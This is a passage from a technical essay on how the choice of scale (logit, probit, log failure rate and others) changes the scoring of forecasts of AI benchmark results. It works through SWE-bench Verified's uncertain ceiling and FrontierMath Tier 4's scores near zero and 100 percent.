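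Andreassen and colleagues fit their line in logits but report departures from it in percentage points. They call a model effectively robust if its accuracy on the new set is above the line, and they found that models pre-trained on large datasets gain this advantage during further training and then lose it as their accuracy rises. Measuring the advantage in percentage points could account for part of this decline. On CIFAR-10, a constant advantage of 0.3 logits would be 7.3 points for a model that scored 50 percent on the old set and 0.9 points for one that scored 99 percent. The advantage in points would never reach zero, however, so the scale cannot explain an advantage that disappears completely.

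### What a scale assumes about the tasks

Suppose that a model solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability. Its score is then the share of tasks it has the ability to solve, and recovering the ability from the score requires knowing how the difficulties are distributed. The probit recovers the ability (up to a choice of zero and unit) if the difficulties follow a normal distribution, and the logit does if they follow a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails.

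The logit and probit scales are similar near the middle of the score range and differ more towards the ends. An increase from 50 to 90 percent is 1.7 times as large in logits as in probits, and an increase from 99 to 99.9 percent is three times as large. Choosing between the scales amounts to guessing how many very hard tasks a benchmark contains, and that number can vary between benchmarks.

No single scale of ability describes a benchmark exactly if some questions get harder for stronger models. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and tracked each question across the models of a series and across image sizes. Average accuracy stayed below 20 percent in 30.7 percent of these question histories. In about a third of those low-accuracy histories, the probability of the right answer rose by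 more than 0.05 with more computing power, but in 27.8 percent it fell by more than 0.05.

### Scales from language-model research

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it, such as the amount of computation used in training. Most of them predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark accuracy directly:

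−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, C is the training computation, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0. The guessing score is estimated from ten very small models rather than assumed.

They chose the formula because it produces an S-shape. On some benchmarks accuracy speeds up at low training budgets and slows down at high ones, and a plain power law for accuracy cannot do both. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

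ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α · ln C

If the law holds, progress measured on the scale ln(−ln p) is the same for each doubling of computation. The resulting S-curve is lopsided and steepest at a score of 37 percent, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50 percent.

Another candidate is the logarithm of the failure rate, ln(1 − p). Krajewski and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others in which the log of the average error rate is nearly linear in loss.

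The table shows the error on each scale for a forecast of 90 percent when the outcome is 95 percent, and for a forecast of 10 percent when the outcome is 5 percent. To make the first error comparable across scales, the last column gives the forecast that would have had the same error if the outcome had been 50 percent.

| Scale | Formula | End it stretches | 90 against 95 | 10 against 5 | Equally bad forecast of 50 |
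|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100p | neither | −5 | +5 | 45.0 |
| Log accuracy | ln p | bottom | −0.054 | +0.693 | 47.4 |
| Log failure rate | ln(1 − p) | top | +0.693 | −0.054 | 0.0 |
| Log of minus log accuracy | ln(−ln p) | top, and the bottom weakly | +0.720 | −0.263 | 24.1 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | both | −0.363 | +0.363 | 35.8 |
| Logit | ln(p / (1 − p)) | both, more than the probit | −0.747 | +0.747 | 32.1 |

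Errors in log failure rate and in ln(−ln p) have the opposite sign to errors in the score, because both quantities fall as the score rises. The second logarithm in ln(−ln p) matters a lot because errors in −ln p alone equal the log accuracy ratio with its sign reversed, which makes a miss near the top look tiny.

The log failure rate gives the oddest result in the last column. The forecaster predicted twice as many failures as occurred. For an outcome of 50 percent, an equal error on this scale would be to predict that the model fails every task. The scale works well for comparing high scores, but it is a poor choice for a set of benchmarks whose scores differ widely.

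Near the ceiling, logits, log failure rates and ln(−ln p) all give almost the same error. For a forecast of 98 percent against an outcome of 99 percent, the absolute errors are 0.703 in logits, 0.693 in log failure rate and 0.698 in ln(−ln p). Any of the three can be used to score forecasts of nearly solved benchmarks. The probit still gives a different error, because it assumes fewer very hard tasks.

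If two forecasts fall on the same side of an outcome, the nearer one has the smaller error on every one of these scales, because stretching a scale cannot move it past the other. When the forecasts fall on opposite sides, the choice of scale can change which one is closer. For example, if the outcome is 90 percent and the forecasts are 80 and 95.5 percent, the lower forecast is closer in logits (an error of 0.81 against 0.86), but the higher one is closer in probits (0.41 against 0.44).

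### Testing the formulas on larger models

A formula that fits past results well may still predict new ones badly. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted their law to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. They left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those results were too noisy. They compared their law with a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law, whose slope can change at a transition point.

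Across 12 benchmarks, the mean absolute error was 2.03 points for the simple law and 2.54 for the flexible one. The difference is not decisive, because each law did better on six benchmarks. The simple law had a much smaller error on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (1.9 points against 5.6), but a much larger one on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test (2.6 against 0.4).

In a further comparison, Krajewski and colleagues added two-stage methods, which predict the model's loss first and then convert it into accuracy. The mean absolute error was 4.4 points when the conversion used a straight line and 4.7 when it used a logistic curve, against 1.5 for the simple law and 2.0 for the flexible one. The team attributes the larger errors to error accumulating over the two stages, which seems right, and the result is not evidence against the logit. None of the four methods models accuracy directly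 as a logistic function of the logarithm of computation, which would be the natural rival to their law.

The same comparison shows that a higher R-squared does not guarantee better predictions. The flexible formula had the higher average R-squared on the data used for fitting, 0.993 against 0.986, yet it predicted the larger models less accurately. The image-classifier results include only the quality of the fit, so they do not show which scale would predict new models best.

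The paper reports its errors in points and as percentages of the score, and each gives a different picture of which benchmarks are hard to predict. For the simple law:

| Benchmark | Error in points | Percentage error | Approximate logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.55% | 0.08 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% | 0.23 |

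The last column roughly converts the errors to logits. Dividing the point error by the percentage error gives the score p, which is about 93 percent for SciQ, 11 percent for LBPP and 58 percent for GSM8K. Dividing the point error, written as a fraction, by p(1 − p) then gives the error in logits. GSM8K's error is eleven times SciQ's in points but only three times in logits. LBPP looks worst in percentage terms mainly because the models solve so few of its tasks.

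### What a bound does and does not fix

Zhao and colleagues tested directly what happens when one forces predictions to stay between 0 and 100 percent. Their main formula is for the failure rate L of a model whose language component has N parameters, when the image enters it as R visual tokens (the pieces into which the system divides an image):

L = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

The constant e is the failure rate that remains however large N and R become. The formula can predict an L above 1 when N or R is small. Their bounded version puts the same kind of expression inside a logistic function, L = σ(c + A / N^α + B / R^β), so every predicted L lies between 0 and 1.

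They then left out some model sizes, some image sizes, or both at once, refitted the two formulas and predicted the missing results. Where the missing sizes lay inside the range used for fitting, the typical errors of the two versions (the root mean squares) differed by at most 0.12 points. At the ends of the range the results were mixed:

| What they left out at the ends of the range | Error, unbounded | Error, bounded | Impossible predictions, unbounded |
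|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 7.38 points | 7.18 points | 6 |
| Image sizes | 8.29 points | 11.79 points | 0 |
| Both | 6.97 points | 8.26 points | 36 |

The bounded formula made no impossible predictions, but it was less accurate in two of the three tests. Zhao and colleagues moved the unbounded formula's impossible predictions to the nearest limit before computing its error, a simple fix that any forecaster can make. The scoring scale may also have favored the unbounded formula, because they fitted the bounded one by minimising errors in logits but judged both in percentage points.

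The close agreement inside the range is expected, because the slope of the logit varies only from 4.0 to 4.8 between 30 and 70 percent, which makes a curve in percentages nearly indistinguishable from a curve in logits. The choice of formula also made almost no practical difference. When Zhao and colleagues used each version to pick the best model and image size for a given budget, the two agreed in at least 98.3 percent of cases. A bound on the predicted scores is useful, but it does not show that the logistic curve is the right one.

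### Reasons for choosing a scale

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, because an error of 1,000 cases means something different at the peak of an outbreak than at its start. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. Case counts have no upper limit, so the logarithm doesn't carry over to benchmark scores, but two of their reasons for using it still apply.

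One is that an error on the right scale measures how badly the forecaster misjudged the underlying process. An epidemic grows exponentially, so the error in logs is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. The logit does the same job for a benchmark if its scores follow a logistic curve over time. Suppose the forecaster knows today's logit s, expects it to grow by r₁ a year, and it actually grows by r₂ a year. After t years,

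logit error = (s + r₁t) − (s + r₂t) = t(r₁ − r₂)

A forecast of 90 percent, made two years before an outcome of 95 percent, therefore underestimates progress by 0.37 logits a year. If Krajewski and colleagues' law describes the scores better, the same argument favors measuring error on the scale ln(−ln p), with the logarithm of computation in place of time.

The other reason is to keep the typical error about the same size at every level, so that no group of forecasts dominates the average. In European COVID-19 forecasts, Bosse and colleagues found that the error grew roughly in proportion to the forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, so taking logarithms makes the typical error nearly the same at every level. Applying their reasoning to the sampling noise of a benchmark with n tasks leads to another scale, 2 · arcsin(√p), on which the noise is 1/√n at every score. In logits, the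 noise with 500 tasks rises from 0.09 at a score of 50 percent to 0.45 at 99 percent.

The two reasons conflict, and which one matters more depends on where the errors come from. A forecast for next year usually misses because the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress, and the logit scale suits that kind of error. The arcsine scale is better if two scores differ only because of which tasks happened to be included in the test. It stretches differences near 100 percent much less than the logit scale does, so the gap between 90 and 95 percent counts the same as the gap between 40.4 and 50 percent.

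### Which verdicts change with the scale

Some ways of scoring a forecast do not require choosing a scale. Interval coverage, for example, is the same on every increasing scale, so the 2025 survey's 80 percent intervals had the same coverage in points and in logits.

The log score has a similar property. It applies to forecasts that give a full probability distribution, and it is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Moving to a new scale h divides each forecaster's density at the outcome y by the slope h′(y). Both log scores therefore change by −ln h′(y), and the difference between them stays the same. As Bosse and colleagues note, the question of the right scale does not arise for the log score. However, the log score penalizes an occasional bad miss very severely.

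Scores based on distance do change. They include the absolute error, the squared error and the pinball loss, which weights misses above and below a predicted quantile differently. Another is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the absolute error to full distributions:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(x) − 1(x ≥ y) )² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least the outcome y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

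Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 90 and 99 percent, another predicts exactly 92, and the outcome is 95. For the first forecaster, F is 0.5 everywhere between 90 and 99, so the squared gap is 0.25 across all nine points and the CRPS is 2.25. The second forecaster does worse, with a CRPS of 3. The ranking reverses in logits. There, 90 and 99 percent are 2.40 apart, so the first forecaster's CRPS is 0.60, while the second's is 0.50. The logit scale stretches differences near 100 percent, which heavily penalises the first forecaster for giving 99 percent a 50 percent chance.

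The choice of scale can also change which of two range forecasts scores better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes the interval score, which for an 80 percent range is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 98 percent, a range of 88 to 97 percent scores 19 in percentage points, and a range of 75 to 99 percent scores 24. In logits, the wider range has the better score, 3.5 against 5.6.

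Bosse and colleagues measured how much this matters, using seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 places. Taking logarithms changed the models' ranking on individual forecasts little, but it noticeably changed their ranking by average score, because large counts dominate the average on the original scale. The combined forecast that the organisers recommended ranked first on both scales. Bosse and colleagues advise reporting log-scale scores alongside the ordinary ones, and *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* did so for projections in England.

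One has to transform the forecast and the outcome before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes the score improper, which means that forecasters can expect a better result by reporting something other than what they believe. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1.0, the best strategy under such a score was to report a spread of 0.9. Dividing by a baseline's average error, as the skill measure does, also makes a score technically improper, though forecasters generally regard this as harmless.

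### Averages do not convert back

Suppose a model scores 50, 90 and 99 percent on three benchmarks. The mean score is 79.7 percent. The mean of the logits is 2.26, which converts back to 90.6 percent. Both are valid summaries, but they measure different things, so a forecast of one should not be scored against the other. The same problem affects the mean log pass rate on programming problems, which Krajewski and colleagues say OpenAI predicted for GPT-4 from much smaller models. If a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, the mean pass rate is 50 percent, but averaging the logs and converting back gives 30 percent.

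Uncertainty about a single benchmark has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs form a normal distribution in logits, centred on 95 percent with a standard deviation of one logit. The median forecast is 95 percent, but the mean in percentages is about 93, because the score can fall further below 95 than it can rise above it. A median converted from one increasing scale to another is still the median, and it minimises the expected absolute error on each, so forecasters who report medians need not know in advance which of these scales the judge will use. Under squared error the best report is the mean, which depends on the scale.

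## SWE-bench Verified: scoring a forecast when the ceiling is unknown

The logit errors calculated so far depend on the assumption that a model could solve every task. That assumption is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because some of its 500 software problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The 2025 survey's median forecast for this benchmark was 88 percent, and the outcome was 80.9. If the faulty tests limit the best possible score to 90 percent, a forecast of 88 means that models will solve nearly every solvable problem, and the seven-point miss is a much larger logit error than it would be with a ceiling of 100.

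### A logit with its own floor and ceiling

For a benchmark with floor g and ceiling c, the adjusted logit of a score p is

adjusted logit(p) = ln( (p − g) / (c − p) )

This is the ordinary logit of the rescaled score (p − g) / (c − g). On a multiple-choice test with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 95, a score of 60 percent has an adjusted logit of 0, because it lies halfway between the two.

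SWE-bench Verified has a floor of practically zero, since a random change to the code will almost never fix a bug. With g = 0, the error of a forecast f against an outcome a is

adjusted logit error = ln( f / a ) + ln( (c − a) / (c − f) )

The log accuracy ratio, ln(f / a), is 0.084 here for any ceiling. The other term is the logarithm of the room left above the outcome divided by the room left above the forecast, and it grows without limit as the ceiling c falls towards f. At a ceiling of 95 percent, there were 14.1 points of room above the outcome and 7 above the forecast. The logarithm of 14.1/7 is 0.70, so the total error is 0.78.

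The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings. The skill column uses a no-change forecast of 62 percent, and the last column gives the survey's OSWorld forecast (60 percent against 72.6) for comparison.

| Assumed ceiling | SWE-bench error | SWE-bench skill | OSWorld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.55 | 0.42 | −0.57 |
| 95% | +0.78 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| 90% | +1.60 | −0.15 | −0.74 |
| 85% | undefined | undefined | −0.89 |

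If both benchmarks have a ceiling of 90 percent, the SWE-bench error is more than twice the OSWorld error instead of about equal to it, and a no-change forecast would have been more accurate than the survey. At a ceiling of 88 percent the SWE-bench error is infinite, and below that it is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The percentage-point error is 7.1 in every row.

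### How a test can reject a correct solution

The problems in SWE-bench come from bug reports and feature requests that 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. A model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that the original fix made pass, and other tests that check that nothing else broke. For the Verified version, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable subset.

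OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after the review. One problem, from the code checker pylint, requires a program to read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. Other tests are too wide, such as those for a problem from the mathematics library SymPy. Its description covers one bug, but its tests come from a fix for three, and models often repair the described bug and fail on the other two.

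Let e be the share of problems with such faults, and q the highest probability with which a model can pass a faulty problem. If every sound problem is solvable, the ceiling is

c = 1 − e(1 − q)

An audit estimates e. The ceiling is 1 − e only if q is zero, and q can be higher because a model that guesses or remembers the name get_annotation passes the pylint problem.

### Estimates of the ceiling

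Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores to about 80 percent in 2025. It cited an error rate of 5 to 10 percent and noted that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run.

The error rate comes from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They found 85 problems that none of the top five submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35 percent rate to all 85 unsolved problems implies that about 6 percent of the benchmark is invalid. Including problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved raises the estimate to 10 percent. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound.

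OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4 percent. The tests were too narrow in 35.5 percent and too wide in 18.8 percent, and 5.1 percent had other faults. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If no model can pass any of them, the ceiling is 83.6 percent and the survey's forecast of 88 was impossible.

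The two audits seem to disagree mainly about what counts as a fault. Applying Brand and Denain's 35 percent fault rate to OpenAI's 138 problems gives 48 faulty ones, or 9.7 percent of the benchmark, close to their upper estimate. OpenAI also counted problems that were "extremely difficult or impossible", so its 82 faulty problems include some that a model might pass.

The 87 percent can only be a lower bound on the ceiling, because the problems no model has solved may still be solvable. The figure also predates a major upgrade to Epoch AI's testing software in February 2026, which improved the models' results significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. A model that solved all 484 but would have failed the other 16 would score 100 percent on Epoch AI's version and 96.8 percent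 on the full set. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller, because models have solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

### Scores above the supposed limit

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score appeared to be near a ceiling. It had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released that February, scored 80.8 and 80.6. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, and in July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0 percent, the highest published score known as of early October. The last two scores are averages over five runs.

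Opus 5's score of 96.0 percent means it solved 480 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the 500, so even if Opus 5 solved all 418 others, it must have passed at least 62 of the faulty ones on average. If the audit was right about the faults, then q, the share of faulty problems passed, is at least about 0.76.

OpenAI had already suggested that such results occur because models have seen the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter, edit_only, that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce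 parts of some problems or their reference solutions word for word. This is strong evidence of exposure, but we cannot tell from it how many points the exposure adds to a model's score.

Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorisation affected Mythos Preview's scores. A Claude-based auditor compared every solution with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the problems for which any compared model's probability exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. That lead was 13.1 points on the full Verified set, so Anthropic has a good case that memorisation does not explain most of it.

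The case is weaker for the ceiling. Anthropic concedes that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, and a few points matter a lot when the score is 93.9. An auditor that looks for copied code could miss a model that remembers only the name of a function. Some of the 62 passes may instead be good guesses, since OpenAI allows that a model might think of creating get_annotation. Others may be on problems that the engineers wrongly faulted. The published figures do not show how many of the 62 each explanation accounts for.

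The division hardly matters for scoring the survey, because forecasters were predicting the best reported score. The relevant ceiling is therefore the highest score a developer could report, whether or not the model had seen the answers. That ceiling is at least about 96 percent, which puts the error of the 88 percent forecast between 0.55 and 0.72 logits. Epoch AI was right to doubt a cap near 80 percent, and the record passed 88 percent a little over three months after the survey's deadline.

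Measuring how good models are at programming requires a different ceiling, which is the share of problems that a competent programmer could solve from the description alone. That share may well be lower than 96 percent. Kearns lists labelling errors and contamination together as distortions of benchmark results, but here they shift scores in opposite directions, and both can substantially affect a high score.

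METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures a ceiling from human work instead. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR asked project maintainers whether they would accept the models' solutions and the human-written reference solutions. They accepted only 68 percent of the reference solutions, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. But a model could do better than the human solutions, and an adjusted logit with c = 0.68 would then be undefined.

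Several organisations have given up on the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, lists it as archived, and Epoch AI labels it flawed while still citing its old error rate of 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken. That would suggest a ceiling of about 70 percent, yet Anthropic reports 79.2 percent for Opus 5 and 80 percent for Claude Fable 5.

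### Why early scores cannot reveal the ceiling

A forecaster might hope to avoid audits altogether by fitting a sigmoid to the scores and letting the fit choose the ceiling. This doesn't work while scores are still far from the top. Take two curves, with t in years:

- Curve A, ceiling 100 percent: p = σ(t − 3)
- Curve B, ceiling 90 percent: p = 0.90 · σ( 1.09(t − 3) + 0.25 )

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
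|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 3.4 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 87.4% |
| 7 | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The curves differ by at most 0.8 points until scores reach 60 percent, while the sampling noise of a 50 percent score on 500 tasks is 2.2 points. By year 7 the curves are 9 points apart. Even a curve with a ceiling of 80 percent can stay within about 2 points of curve A while scores are between 5 and 60 percent.

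The growth rate shows why. For a sigmoid with a floor of zero, steepness b and ceiling c, the relative growth rate of the score is

(dp/dt) / p = b(1 − p/c)

The relative growth rate falls in a straight line as p rises, reaching zero at the ceiling, c. To find c, a forecaster therefore has to measure how fast the rate falls at low scores and extend the line to zero. At a score of 5 percent, curve A grows at a relative rate of 0.95 a year and curve B at 1.03. At 60 percent, the rates are 0.40 and 0.36. To tell the curves apart, a forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within less than a tenth of its value, using a handful of noisy scores that different companies obtained with different software.

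Waiting for scores to level off before estimating the ceiling is safer, but the estimate can still be wrong. In February 2026, a fit to the latest scores could easily have put the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified near 81 percent, and two months later the record was 93.9 percent.

An unknown ceiling makes progress hard to measure even without a forecast. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter described a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. By this method, the rise from 80.8 to 93.9 percent increased the estimated horizon from 6 hours to 34.4. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to level off well below 100 percent, and without a known ceiling the horizons "could really be anything". The rise in score is 1.30 logits if the ceiling is 100 percent and 2.13 if it is 96.

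### Choosing a ceiling anyway

The simplest choice is to fix the ceiling at 100 percent, which a forecaster can do before seeing any data. For reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, this was more accurate than using the ceilings the audits implied. But it makes forecasts too high when the benchmark's faults do prevent models from passing tasks. If scores follow curve B and the forecaster extrapolates along curve A, the forecast for year 6 is 8 points too high and above the highest score a model could achieve.

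Auditing the problems adds information that the scores do not contain. But auditors usually start from the problems that models fail, and they can tell that a test is unfair more easily than they can tell whether a model will pass it anyway. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of 83.6 percent, but reported scores have exceeded that by more than 12 points. A backtest must also exclude any audit published after its cut-off, because using it would be leakage. Brand and Denain published theirs in June 2025, nearly five months after the survey closed.

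A forecaster can also give the ceiling a prior, a probability distribution that the fit updates with the data. The data may change it very little. Someone who starts with even odds on curves A and B and sees four yearly scores that follow curve A up to 50 percent should typically end up with odds of only about 57 to 43, even if the only noise is from sampling 500 tasks. Forecasts for later years would thus depend mostly on the prior. A prior that covered only 90 to 95 percent, the range one gets from Epoch AI's error rate, would have ruled out Opus 5's score, so it seems wise to leave some probability all the way up to 100 percent.

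The judge of a forecast, unlike the forecaster, can report the error under several ceilings. This is honest, but it may not settle whether the forecast had skill, because the survey's skill is positive at a ceiling of 95 percent and negative at 90. Whoever picks the ceilings can also bias the result. For this forecast, I would report the 7.1-point miss first, then the logit errors at ceilings of 100 and 96 percent.

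### A ceiling that excuses the forecast

There is an obvious objection to adjusting for the ceiling at all: if people can choose it after the outcome, they can excuse any miss. A forecaster who said 88 percent could claim to have meant 88 percent of the solvable problems, and then set

c = a / f = 80.9 / 88 = 91.9 percent

The forecast becomes 0.88 × 91.9 = 80.9 percent, which matches the actual score. This excuse would have seemed plausible in January 2026, because it requires 8.1 percent of the problems to be faulty and Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 percent. Any forecast that was too high can be excused the same way. Those who forecast too low can blame contamination, arguing that the score would have been lower if the models had not seen the problems.

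The trick rescales the forecast but not the outcome. If both numbers stay as reported, lowering the ceiling makes the error larger, as in the first table. The survey asked for the reported score, so respondents had to allow for faulty problems in their forecasts. Some apparently did, since Epoch AI writes that reasoning about saturation led to forecasts close to a saturation point of roughly 90 percent. If they assumed that ceiling, the median forecast was wrong by 1.60 logits when measured against it.

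The best protection is to choose the ceiling before the outcome is known, apply it to every forecaster and to the no-change forecast, and drop it if a later score exceeds it. The score of 96.0 percent rules out 91.9 as a limit on reported scores. If a forecaster attributes the higher scores to memorised answers, the outcome of 80.9 percent needs correcting too, because OpenAI found signs of the same problem in every frontier model it tested.

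## FrontierMath: scores near zero and at 100 percent

Scores exactly at the floor or ceiling cause problems even for a forecaster who knows the true ceiling. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, illustrates both problems because its best score rose from a few percent to nearly 100 percent in 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote its research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and earns one point only if the answer is correct.

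### One run's score and the problems ever solved

Tier 4 started in July 2025 with 50 problems. Two of them are public samples, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that scores are based on the other 48. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent. Solving two of the 48 problems gives 4.2 percent and solving three gives 6.3 percent, so no run can score exactly 5 percent. The website AI World gives 6.3 percent, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

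Later records on the original problems come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last two rows of the table use scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* on a corrected set of problems.

| Model | Problems scored | Solved | Score | Solved so far by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48, original | 3 | 6.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 48, original | 6 | 13% | 9 |
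| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48, original | 15 | 31% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 48, original | 18 | 38% | at least 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41, corrected | 36 | 87.8% | at least 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41, corrected | 40 | 97.6% | all |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems in the corrected set. Two are again public, which leaves 41 for scoring. A score of 97.6 percent means 40 of those 41 were solved (42 of 43 would be 97.7 percent). OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, so Astra's score may be the best of several runs.

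The last column counts the problems that any model has solved in any attempt. In September 2026, Astra solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Astra's published score was still 40 of 41. QbitAI suggests that Astra got a different problem wrong in that run.

A forecasting question has to specify which of the two numbers to forecast. The count of problems ever solved cannot fall, and it rises with the number of attempts as well as with the models' ability. When GPT-5 Pro held the record, the two numbers were 6 and 9 out of 48, a difference of 0.48 logits. In September 2026, one had a logit of 3.7 and the other was at 100 percent, where the logit is infinite.

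### One problem more or less near zero

Suppose someone had forecast a best score of 5 percent at launch. If the best model solves two of the 48 problems, the forecast is 20 percent too high, and if it solves three, the forecast is 20 percent too low. Solving the third problem raises the score by half, but by only 2.1 percentage points. The logit is no less sensitive here, rising by 0.43.

Relative error measures fail when a model scores exactly zero. AI World lists Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 among the models that scored 0 percent on Tier 4. For these models, the percentage error divides by zero, and the log accuracy ratio and the logit error are infinite for any forecast above zero. A model that scores zero may still have some ability. If it has a 6 percent chance of solving each problem, it has about a 5 percent chance of solving none of 48.

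Technical faults also matter more when scores are near zero. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts and were generally marked incorrect. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2 percent. One correct answer among those eight would have doubled its score.

The difficulty has already recurred on a newer test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra solved two, so solving one more would again raise the best score by half.

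### Adding half a problem

The usual repair for infinite logits adds half a problem to the number solved and half to the number not solved. For x solved problems out of n,

repaired logit = ln( (x + 0.5) / (n − x + 0.5) )

On the full corrected set of 43 problems, a model that solves 42 gets ln(42.5/1.5) = 3.34, and one that solves all 43 gets ln(43.5/0.5) = 4.47. Solving the last problem therefore adds 1.12 logits, while going from 21 to 22 adds 0.09. On the 41 scored problems, the top two values are 3.30 and 4.42, also 1.12 apart.

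The reason for choosing a half is that it nearly removes a bias. Suppose the model solves each problem with probability p, and we add some number a to both counts. Expanding the two logarithms around the expected counts, np and n(1 − p), gives

average repaired logit ≈ logit(p) + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2p) / ( np(1 − p) )

and the second term disappears when a is 0.5. But the expansion is accurate only if the model can expect to solve many problems and also to fail many. With one failure or none, the half is little more than a convention, and the result depends heavily on it. Adding 0.1 instead would give a perfect score on 43 problems a logit of 6.07, and adding 1 would give it 3.78.

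The forecast needs the same repair as the outcome. Otherwise a correct forecast of 40 out of 41 gets an error of 0.39, because the forecast has a logit of 3.69 and the repaired outcome has a logit of 3.30. Replacing x with nf in the formula fixes this and also gives a forecast of 100 percent a finite logit.

A perfect score on n problems has a repaired logit of ln(2n + 1), which grows from 4.42 for 41 problems to 6.91 for 500. This is reasonable because 500 successes in a row are stronger evidence of a low failure rate than 41 are. However, one cannot compare forecasts of perfect scores on benchmarks of different sizes as if the outcomes were the same.

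### Clipping

A cruder repair is to clip the scores. With a limit of 99 percent, for example, any score above 99 percent becomes 99 percent, and any score below 1 percent becomes 1 percent. The table shows the logit errors of three forecasts under two limits and under the half-problem repair for 41 problems. An outcome of 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of 41 problems solved.

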